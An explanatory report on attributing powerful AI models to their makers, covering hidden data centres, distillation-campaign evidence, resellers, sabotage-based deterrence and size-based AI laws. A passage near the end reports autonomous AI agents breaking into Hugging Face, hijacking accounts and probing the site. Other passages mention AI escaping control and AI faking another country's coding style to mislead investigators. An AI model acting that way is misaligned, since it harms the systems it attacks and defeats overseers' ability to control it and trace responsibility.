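A rich maker could also try to hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100-equivalents could run on the seabed, but that the repairs a large training run needs would be extremely difficult there. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but a finished underwater site would be much harder to find. A data center in a mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining. Either plan would be expensive and require control of the surrounding land or water, so the builder would most likely be a state.

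### What inspectors could add

Finding a data centre doesn't identify the project inside it, because cloud companies rent their machines to AI developers under contracts that are often secret. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips at Omaha, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". For Horinger it names Huawei as the owner and gives no user. It describes the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, as OpenAI and Oracle's, and took some of its information from a report by a third company, Crusoe. If a dangerous model came out of such a building, investigators would question the owner first, but the owner may not have built the model.

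*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes what a state can learn about another on its own from what it can learn with the other's cooperation. Satellites and spies can reveal the broad shape of a country's AI effort, such as its investment in chips and power stations, but they can't reliably reveal what the chips are computing. Finding that out reliably requires the country to give others access.

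Inspectors could check suspect buildings for undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that they also look for hidden rooms and compare what they see with documents from suppliers of specialised data-centre parts. Other proposals would have inspectors rerun a sample of a developer's declared computations. If the results match, the inspectors know which declared project used the machines.

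Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include fitting data centres with special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that all parties trust to check computations without exposing their secrets. They reach this conclusion despite deliberately assuming that developers could spread training across small sites with little loss, which would make verification harder. But inspectors can only go where a government admits them, so inspection would reveal most about makers in countries that had already agreed to disclosure.

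### Accounts that led to three laboratories

A developer that distills a model it doesn't own has to question that model many times, and the model's owner keeps logs. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had used such logs to trace distillation campaigns against its model Claude to three Chinese developers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

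| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that tied the accounts to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Coordinated timing and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata and signs from the infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

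Metadata are facts about a request other than its text, such as its time and origin. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, which identify machines on the internet, and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It had "high confidence" in each attribution.

Shared payments and coordinated timing suggest that one operator ran many accounts, but they don't identify the operator. An IP address may belong to a reseller rather than the operator. Metadata that match a named employee are much stronger evidence, since the main alternatives are that someone impersonated the employee or that the employee acted alone. The match with MiniMax's product plans is weak evidence by itself, because developers often release models at about the same time. Anthropic also had reason to think the MiniMax campaign was well organised, because the operators moved nearly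 half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic's post describes the evidence but includes no logs, addresses or account details. The company gave technical information to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, who may have been able to test it. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company supports American limits on chip exports to China and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. This interest makes independent confirmation more valuable, though it doesn't make the attribution wrong. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

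In July, after Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against the idea that K3 as a whole came from Fable 5. It is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had announced Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and a developer can add distilled answers late in training. It also has no bearing on the February accusation, which concerned older models. Other AI experts complained that officials had offered no evidence, and that a model's outputs are not under copyright. The copyright point concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether Moonshot did it.

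OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress in February, and in September it accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). The six companies did not respond to The Next Web's requests for comment (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

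Evidence from two AI companies with separate logs is more persuasive than evidence from one. It is harder to say how much the agencies add, because they and the companies may be relying partly on the same evidence. Anthropic passes information to the authorities, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House planned to share intelligence with AI companies.

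Anthropic published new figures in September for seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes lists more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot from May to July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. DeepSeek's campaign averaged more than three times as many exchanges per day as Moonshot's. The list also includes Z.ai and Xiaomi.

### Resellers between the maker and the model

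Distillers seldom connect to a model directly. They go through proxy services, which resell access to American models and keep replacing the accounts that the models' owners close. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that looked like one user's but was passing on requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Tracing an account may therefore lead only to the reseller.

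Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. In that case the developer never had an account, and the customers may not have known they were helping to train a model. Logs could show that someone had collected the material, but not who trained on it.

These traces reveal makers that rely heavily on someone else's online service. They miss a laboratory that trains on its own data, and anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on private machines. A small team that asks Claude for 10,000 examples of good code would look much like an ordinary customer. Logs also can't show how much the answers a developer collected contributed to its finished model. Lineage tests might help, but their designers have mostly tested them on models derived in other ways.

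### Registers, invoices and customer checks

If developers had to register their models, investigators could start with a list of developers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for a national register of the most advanced models. Each developer would tell the government how much compute and data it had used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model had, what tests it had run and what risks it knew of. The information would stay confidential, so Z.ai could still have launched Ox Alpha anonymously, but the regulator would have known who made it. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, much as employers check a worker's right to work. The United States has no such register, but China has registers for algorithms and chatbots.

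A register would be accurate mainly about makers that want to sell their models. Criminals would not sign up, and a state would be unlikely to register a secret military model in a foreign country. Even so, a register would make an unlisted model on the market suspicious. Hadfield leaves open whether it should also cover a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use.

Cloud companies know which customer pays for which machines, so their records could connect a building to a project. Only two of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require companies that rent out computing to verify their customers' identities. Such checks are most likely to catch large orders, because a request for 100,000 chips raises questions that a $20,000 order does not, and a false identity is harder to maintain for a year than for four days. Anthropic found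 that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it has since tightened the checks there. The stricter checks also apply to the honest small actors those programmes serve.

Sales records can help identify makers that avoid publicity. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose collecting several years of invoices from chip makers, server makers and distributors. They expect that even classified government programmes bought chips through traceable channels at some point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and assigns the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown companies.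 Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Even a tenth of that number would fill a site of the largest size in the table above. The missing chips are probably spread among many small owners, but sales records alone can't rule out a single large hidden cluster.

Building permits often describe a site's generators and name its owner but not its tenants. An incident report is less useful when a developer files it about its own model, because the developer has already identified itself. Misuse reports from companies that host models are more informative about people who haven't identified themselves, because those companies can see what their users ask for.

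### People who might talk

A large project needs many people. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the Abilene site needs a few thousand construction workers, about two years of building and $32 billion. Any of those workers could mention the site to a journalist, but most wouldn't know which model it was for.

Fewer people may know about a powerful model in the future. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online opinion essay, considers a company whose AI systems rapidly improve its own AI research. The company could replace many researchers with AI workers, divide the remaining staff into isolated teams and use AI to monitor their computers for leaks. A few senior people might then direct a very large project. The author thinks keeping such a project secret is somewhat unlikely but plausible. If it happens, the number of people who know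 about a project will become a worse guide to its size.

An employee who did speak out would also need proof because, according to the essay, a post claiming a breakthrough would sound like the exaggeration the public already hears from AI companies. One reader suggested that the employee would need the model's outputs, logs of its work or a large set of internal messages. Pictures of the data centre would not help much, because machines that do secret research look the same from outside as those that serve customers.

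### From the operator to a state

Cyberattack investigators have long experience of using technical traces to find out who was responsible. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan described attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty about how an intrusion happened, what the attackers were doing, and who was responsible and why, rejecting the common view that a case is either solvable or not. Linking an operator to a state sponsor is usually the hardest step, because logs may identify a machine, and sometimes the person using it, but a ministry's order to that person rarely passes through the victim's computers.

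In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an espionage group, which it calls GTG-20006, had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic could identify the model from its own records. It had the operator's online nickname and knew that the person spoke Russian. To connect the group to the Russian state, it relied on the group's methods, its targets, such as defence bodies and drone makers, and consistency with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

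The choice of targets is the best of these clues, since few private criminals would work so hard to collect Ukrainian military information. Language is weak evidence, because millions of people outside the Russian government speak Russian. The published evidence includes no direct order or payment, so Anthropic said only that the group's behaviour was "consistent with" Russian state espionage.

Investigators could also once assume that an attack needing many skilled people probably had a state behind it. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal. The same report describes how a political activist, several criminals and a state's spies each ran campaigns against many victims that a year earlier would have required a skilled team. When AI does much of the work, an investigator who assumes that a sophisticated attack came from a large group may blame a government for something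 one person did.

The American advisory on distillation was also cautious about the state's role. It said that the six companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It did not say that China had directed the campaigns, and awareness alone would not make China the initiator of the resulting models.

### What an empty search is worth

The absence of evidence can also inform investigators, but how much depends on what the search could have found. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a country contains a secret project, and their search would discover 90% of large projects. If they find nothing, the chance of a large one falls to

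(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If there is a 10% chance that a small project exists, and a search would find only 5% of such projects, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9.5%. These percentages are invented, but small projects are harder to find because they leave less physical evidence. A site with 100,000 chips needs substations, cooling equipment, suppliers and thousands of builders, while 100 chips fit in a container.

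A state can make a secret AI project harder to find. Investigators can use satellites without permission, but they need access to airspace to fly aeroplanes and a utility company's help to get power records, and a government can deny them both. It can also build underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can't fully rule out deliberately hidden sites even of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. If concealment cuts the chance of discovery from 90% to 50%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a large secret project only from 10% to about 5%.

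## Why states, companies and small groups call for different responses

The case for basing the response to a powerful AI on its probable maker rests on two premises. The first is that actors differ in what they want, what they can lose and who has authority over them. A state wants to survive, has cities and industries that an enemy could damage, and has no police force above it. A company wants revenue, and its own government can fine it or close it. A small group may want money, revenge or destruction and may own almost nothing, but police can arrest its members. The second premise is that each tool for restraining an actor works only on some kinds of actor.

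| Tool | What the target must have for it to work | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (a threat of loss) | Something to lose, and a belief that the threat is real | People willing to destroy themselves |
| Treaty | The power to bind everyone inside its borders | Groups that no government controls |
| Licensing | A wish to do business openly | Criminals and foreign armed forces |
| Policing | An address within reach of the police | States, and groups that a state shelters |
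| Denial of chips, weights or abilities | No copy already in hand | Anyone who has downloaded what they need |

Bostrom gave one of the two fullest statements of this argument, for dangerous technologies in general. The other is a strategy paper on AI by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI.

### Small groups that destroy and states that strike first

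*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state's cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world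 output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is a technology that lets small groups cause mass destruction. He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The danger depends on how easy the destruction is to cause and how large it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

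Threats of punishment don't solve this problem, because the apocalyptic residual would go ahead even if certain of being caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. If five actors have a destructive capability and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being of this kind, the chance that any of them is comes to 0.0005%. If ten million people have the capability, about ten of them will be. (The leaders of states are not a random sample of humanity, so the first figure is only a rough guide.)

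Making people less violent would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause a catastrophe, and the number could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving a quantity moves it by 0.3 of a power of ten, so halving the residual removes about 10% of the risk if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and about 5% if it spans six.

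In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have a destructive ability and an incentive to use it. Nuclear-armed submarines made the Cold War more stable because neither side could expect to destroy the other's fleet in a first attack. If submarines had been easy to track, each government would have had reason to strike first, and ordinary fear would have been enough to start a war. Better domestic policing doesn't help, since the government itself is the danger. But because so few actors are involved, a change of attitude in two or three governments could make a large difference, whereas a change in two or three people would not if millions had the capability.

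Bostrom describes two other types. In Type-2b, many actors each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money, as in global warming. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden danger that nobody intended. For example, an American nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because the scientists had overlooked a reaction. Identifying a culprit would not help in either case.

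Bostrom concludes that a world able to withstand black balls of every type would need both preventive policing good enough to intercept any individual or small group and global governance strong enough to restrain states. To show what the policing might involve, he describes everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software checking the recordings in real time. He estimates that this would cost under 1% of world output if each tag costs about $140 a year.

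Bostrom acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of a surveillance system. Such a system would protect a government against small groups, but its citizens would lose much of their protection against the government. Replying to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and warned against relying too much on governance. Hanson's doubt affects how much surveillance is justified, but a threat of punishment that restrains a government may still not restrain a fanatic.

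### Deterring states and denying rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly divides the dangers of AI into three: a rival state that uses superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to dominate other states, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and an AI that escapes human control.

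For rival states they propose deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side dared launch nuclear weapons because the other would have fired back. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before completion. Rivals would have reason to do so whether the project succeeded or ran out of control, since either would threaten their survival. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions as a ladder:

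1. Spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

They argue that states are already close to this situation, and that governments should make it safer by agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the former American official Jacob Stokes set out options for a future in which China reaches AGI first. Sabotage and cyberattack were possible steps, and bombing was the last and most dangerous.

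MAIM is meant for governments that weigh the consequences of their actions. Hendrycks and colleagues regard rogue actors as less predictable, so they would limit what these actors can do instead of trying to influence their choices. States would track advanced chips to stop smuggling, developers would protect their weights from theft, and companies that offer AI would build in safeguards and check their customers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the way governments control uranium to keep it from terrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could have helped such a group do far worse.

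They define rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states". This groups a small, isolated government with terrorists rather than with other states, because they doubt that a threat would restrain it. An ordinary company has no clear place in their scheme. It is a potential target of sabotage if a rival government fears its work, and a partner in denying rogue actors access if it guards its model weights.

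### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

The main objections to MAIM concern what a government can know about a rival's AI project and what it could do about it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly lacks four. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a government would struggle to say which step went too far. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but an AI project may be hidden. It may be hard to tell who has used an AI to attack. And governments don't yet share an understanding of MAIM. The other three features are doubtful: whether a state could still retaliate after being attacked, whether sabotage would succeed, and whether humans would keep control of the technology.

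Wildeford and Delaney also question whether the threat is believable. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese attempt to sabotage an American project could risk nuclear war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the think tank RAND add that the threat might not deter at all, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. This objection is strong because even if sabotage succeeded 80% of the time, a state that raced would have a 20% chance of the prize, while a state that stopped would have none. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state little reason to stop unless sabotage would also do harm beyond the loss of the project, or rivals offer something in return for stopping.

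Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, considers this circular. *Refining MAIM* (2025), its paper on the proposal, points out that a state can't make the threat convincingly until it can see whether its rival has crossed the line, which requires inspections. MIRI also expects sabotage to delay projects rather than stop them, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the war games the paper's author had seen, the American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

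Hendrycks and Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They propose a red line at fully automated AI research, in which a large number of AIs design their successors without human involvement. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact, since nobody has tested precisely which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response. They answer the RAND objection by arguing that MAIM would still be useful if it slowed a determined racer, pushed it towards less risky methods and revealed its intentions.

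They also write that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not it could identify the saboteur. That is right as far as it goes, but the saboteur still has to know whose project it is about to damage, and a rented data centre may house several. The victim will also look for someone to blame. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, and that difficulty in attributing attacks raises the risk of escalation between great powers.

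In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely MAIM is to happen at all. The paper gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American development by six months or more through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even if each step is likely.

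Data centres have already proved vulnerable to attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates but did not attack it. Iran was not trying to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, so the episode is weak evidence about whether MAIM would deter anyone. But it does show that a state can damage a large company's computing infrastructure with cheap weapons, and that it may choose a site in a third country.

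### When the kind of maker misleads

The two premises are plausible for typical states, companies and small groups. They work less well when one kind of actor stands behind another.

States use proxies. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes secretly hiring American criminals to cut cables or blow up data centres. Police who arrested those criminals would have caught the people who carried out the attack and might close the case, while the government that paid them would have lost nothing and could hire others. Responses can still be matched to the type of actor if they are based on who sponsored the attack, but the sponsor is usually the hardest level of attribution to establish. In the meantime, the police should still arrest the hired criminals, whether or not a state paid them.

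A company may also be acting for a state, or start doing so later. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that China's leading AI firms have close ties to the government and must assist it when asked. Delaney observes that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, though he expects Washington to take more control if China starts sabotaging those companies. This creates a largely non-technical problem for MAIM, because threatening a government can stop a company's project only if the government is able to stop the company. MIRI adds that a government may not want to if it fears that interfering would lose the race.

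In the United States, officials may also lack the legal power to intervene. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that if an AI escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut its electricity. Unless the companies involved acted voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Backup generators are another obstacle, since they kept data centres running in two recent cases when the grid connection failed.

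A small faction can control a large organisation, as when an executive hides a project from the board. Threats to the organisation may then not deter the faction. A company would suffer from losing its licence, but the executive may expect to gain enough from the secret model not to care. A general who plans to seize power with an army's AI may even welcome a foreign threat as an excuse for emergency powers. Measures inside the organisation are more useful, such as checks on staff, rules that no one person can start a large training run alone, and protection for employees who report such runs. Bostrom notes that when only a few specialists can use a new biological technique, screening them can reduce the danger for some years, until the technique becomes easy enough for others. Screening employees would similarly reduce the danger from a model while only a few of them can reach its weights.

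Finally, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its maker did not intend, may be dangerous whoever built it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company said it did not yet know which model had been used, Cyber Daily reported. Days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could test their abilities, according to *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026).

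Hugging Face had to detect and contain the intruder before anyone could name its maker, whether that was a criminal, a foreign government or a careless laboratory. The maker's identity mattered afterwards, because OpenAI controlled the models and had records of what they had done. It could stop them and explain the events, which a hostile state would have had no reason to do. But its cooperation had limits. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site on 13 May, two months before the larger breach. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but it has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. An investigator who knew that the maker was a large, legitimate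 company might have wrongly assumed that its own monitoring would catch such behaviour.

### How sure one must be

Officials rarely know the maker for certain, so they need a rule for acting on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is the right party. Let *W* be the cost of acting against the wrong party, and *L* the cost of failing to act against the right one. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and not acting an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is the better choice when

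*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so one can use rough relative numbers. Those in the table are illustrative.

| Response | *W* | *L* | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Suspend a customer's account for a week | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Bomb a data centre | 9 | 1 | 90% |

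Weak evidence is enough to open an inquiry, because an unjustified inquiry wastes some time, while failing to inquire may let the culprit escape. A strike needs stronger evidence, because bombing the wrong data centre could start a war, and not bombing the right one does less harm than it may seem to, as long as other ways of stopping the project remain. The lineage match that was 64% likely to be correct would therefore justify an inquiry, and perhaps a suspension, but not a strike.

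A response has to be based on the probability that the party it would hit was involved. In the earlier chain of four 90% steps, an investigator was 81% sure of the operator but only 66% sure of the sponsor. On this evidence, an official might reasonably suspend the operator's account but only question the government suspected of being the sponsor.

The rule becomes dangerous when officials believe *L* is enormous. If a government thinks a rival's superintelligence would end its independence, it might set *L* at 36 and keep *W* at 9. The threshold for bombing then falls from 90% to 20%. AI Frontiers describes how a fearful government with ambiguous evidence may think waiting is worse than a war. In its example, American officials see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues warned that MAIM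 could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Waiting for better evidence can remove much of the pressure. Suppose the government is 64% sure its suspicion is correct, and a month's delay would settle the question but do 1 unit of harm if it is. Bombing now has an expected harm of 0.36 × 9 = 3.2, and never acting has an expected harm of 0.64 × 36 = 23. Waiting a month has by far the lowest expected harm, at 0.64 × 1 = 0.64. This holds only if a month would settle the question and the rival could not finish in that time, which is why so much of the dispute over MAIM concerns how fast AI would improve and how well states can observe one another.

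Another way to reduce the pressure is to make a rival's success less disastrous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and protect their power grids, networks and data centres so that neither could be crippled by surprise. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which a country would lose everything. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. In the terms of the rule, resilience lowers *L* and so raises the confidence a government needs before it attacks. It also doesn't require attribution, since a power company that has repaired its software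 is safer from a foreign army, a gang and an escaped AI. But resilience is slow and expensive to build, and Hendrycks and Khoja reject Mazarr's forecast of a gradual path.

The simple rule assumes that action against the right party prevents the whole loss. If MIRI is right that sabotage only delays a project, the benefit is smaller. Suppose bombing would prevent a quarter of a loss of 36. The gain is then 9, equal to *W*, and the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. If retaliation for bombing the right party would do more harm than the bombing prevented, no degree of certainty would justify the bombing.

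### What blaming the wrong party costs

The most obvious harm of misattribution is to the innocent party that gets blamed, which may retaliate. The guilty party also goes free, and investigators may stop looking for it. If it planted false clues, it learns that the method works. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and ways of communicating.

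Frequent mistakes also weaken deterrence, even when they fall on parties that nobody would call innocent in general. A government considering an attack compares its chance of punishment if it attacks with its chance of punishment if it doesn't. The deterrent effect is

punishment × (chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent)

If investigators blame a government for 70% of the attacks it commits, but also blame it in 30% of the cases where it did nothing, the threat of punishment deters it only 40% as much as it would if investigators were always right. A government that expects to be blamed either way has little to gain from restraint.

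The harm done by a false accusation depends on who is accused. Against a nuclear-armed state, *W* may include a war, while a large company wrongly cut off from its cloud supplier for a week can usually sue and recover. The same week might put a startup with two months of money left out of business, though the official who ordered the cutoff would hardly be affected. If officials count only the harm that comes back to them, they will accept much weaker evidence against small actors than against large ones.

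## Rules that depend on the size of the developer

Legislators have to decide which developers will have legal duties before anyone knows which models will prove dangerous, and they have mostly decided by size. Model-based rules depend on a property of the model, such as its training compute, and entity-based rules depend on a property of the developer, such as its revenue or research spending. American state laws now combine both tests, while the European Union relies mainly on properties of the model.

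### The thresholds in December 2026

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones (Maldonado, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after weighing seven criteria that include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users (Bullock and colleagues, 2024, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*). The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without new legislation.

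California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whoever trains one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

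Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

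New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Maldonado reports that the original law covered only distilled models and models that cost at least $100 million in compute, and that the amendment replaced both provisions with California's wording. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

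Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary of the auditor's findings.

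In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, covers anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and adds two higher tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

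| Rule | Test of the model | Test of the developer | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable; the Commission can add models below it | None | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
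| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Registration of large developers from 1 January 2027; risk plans and audits from 2028 |
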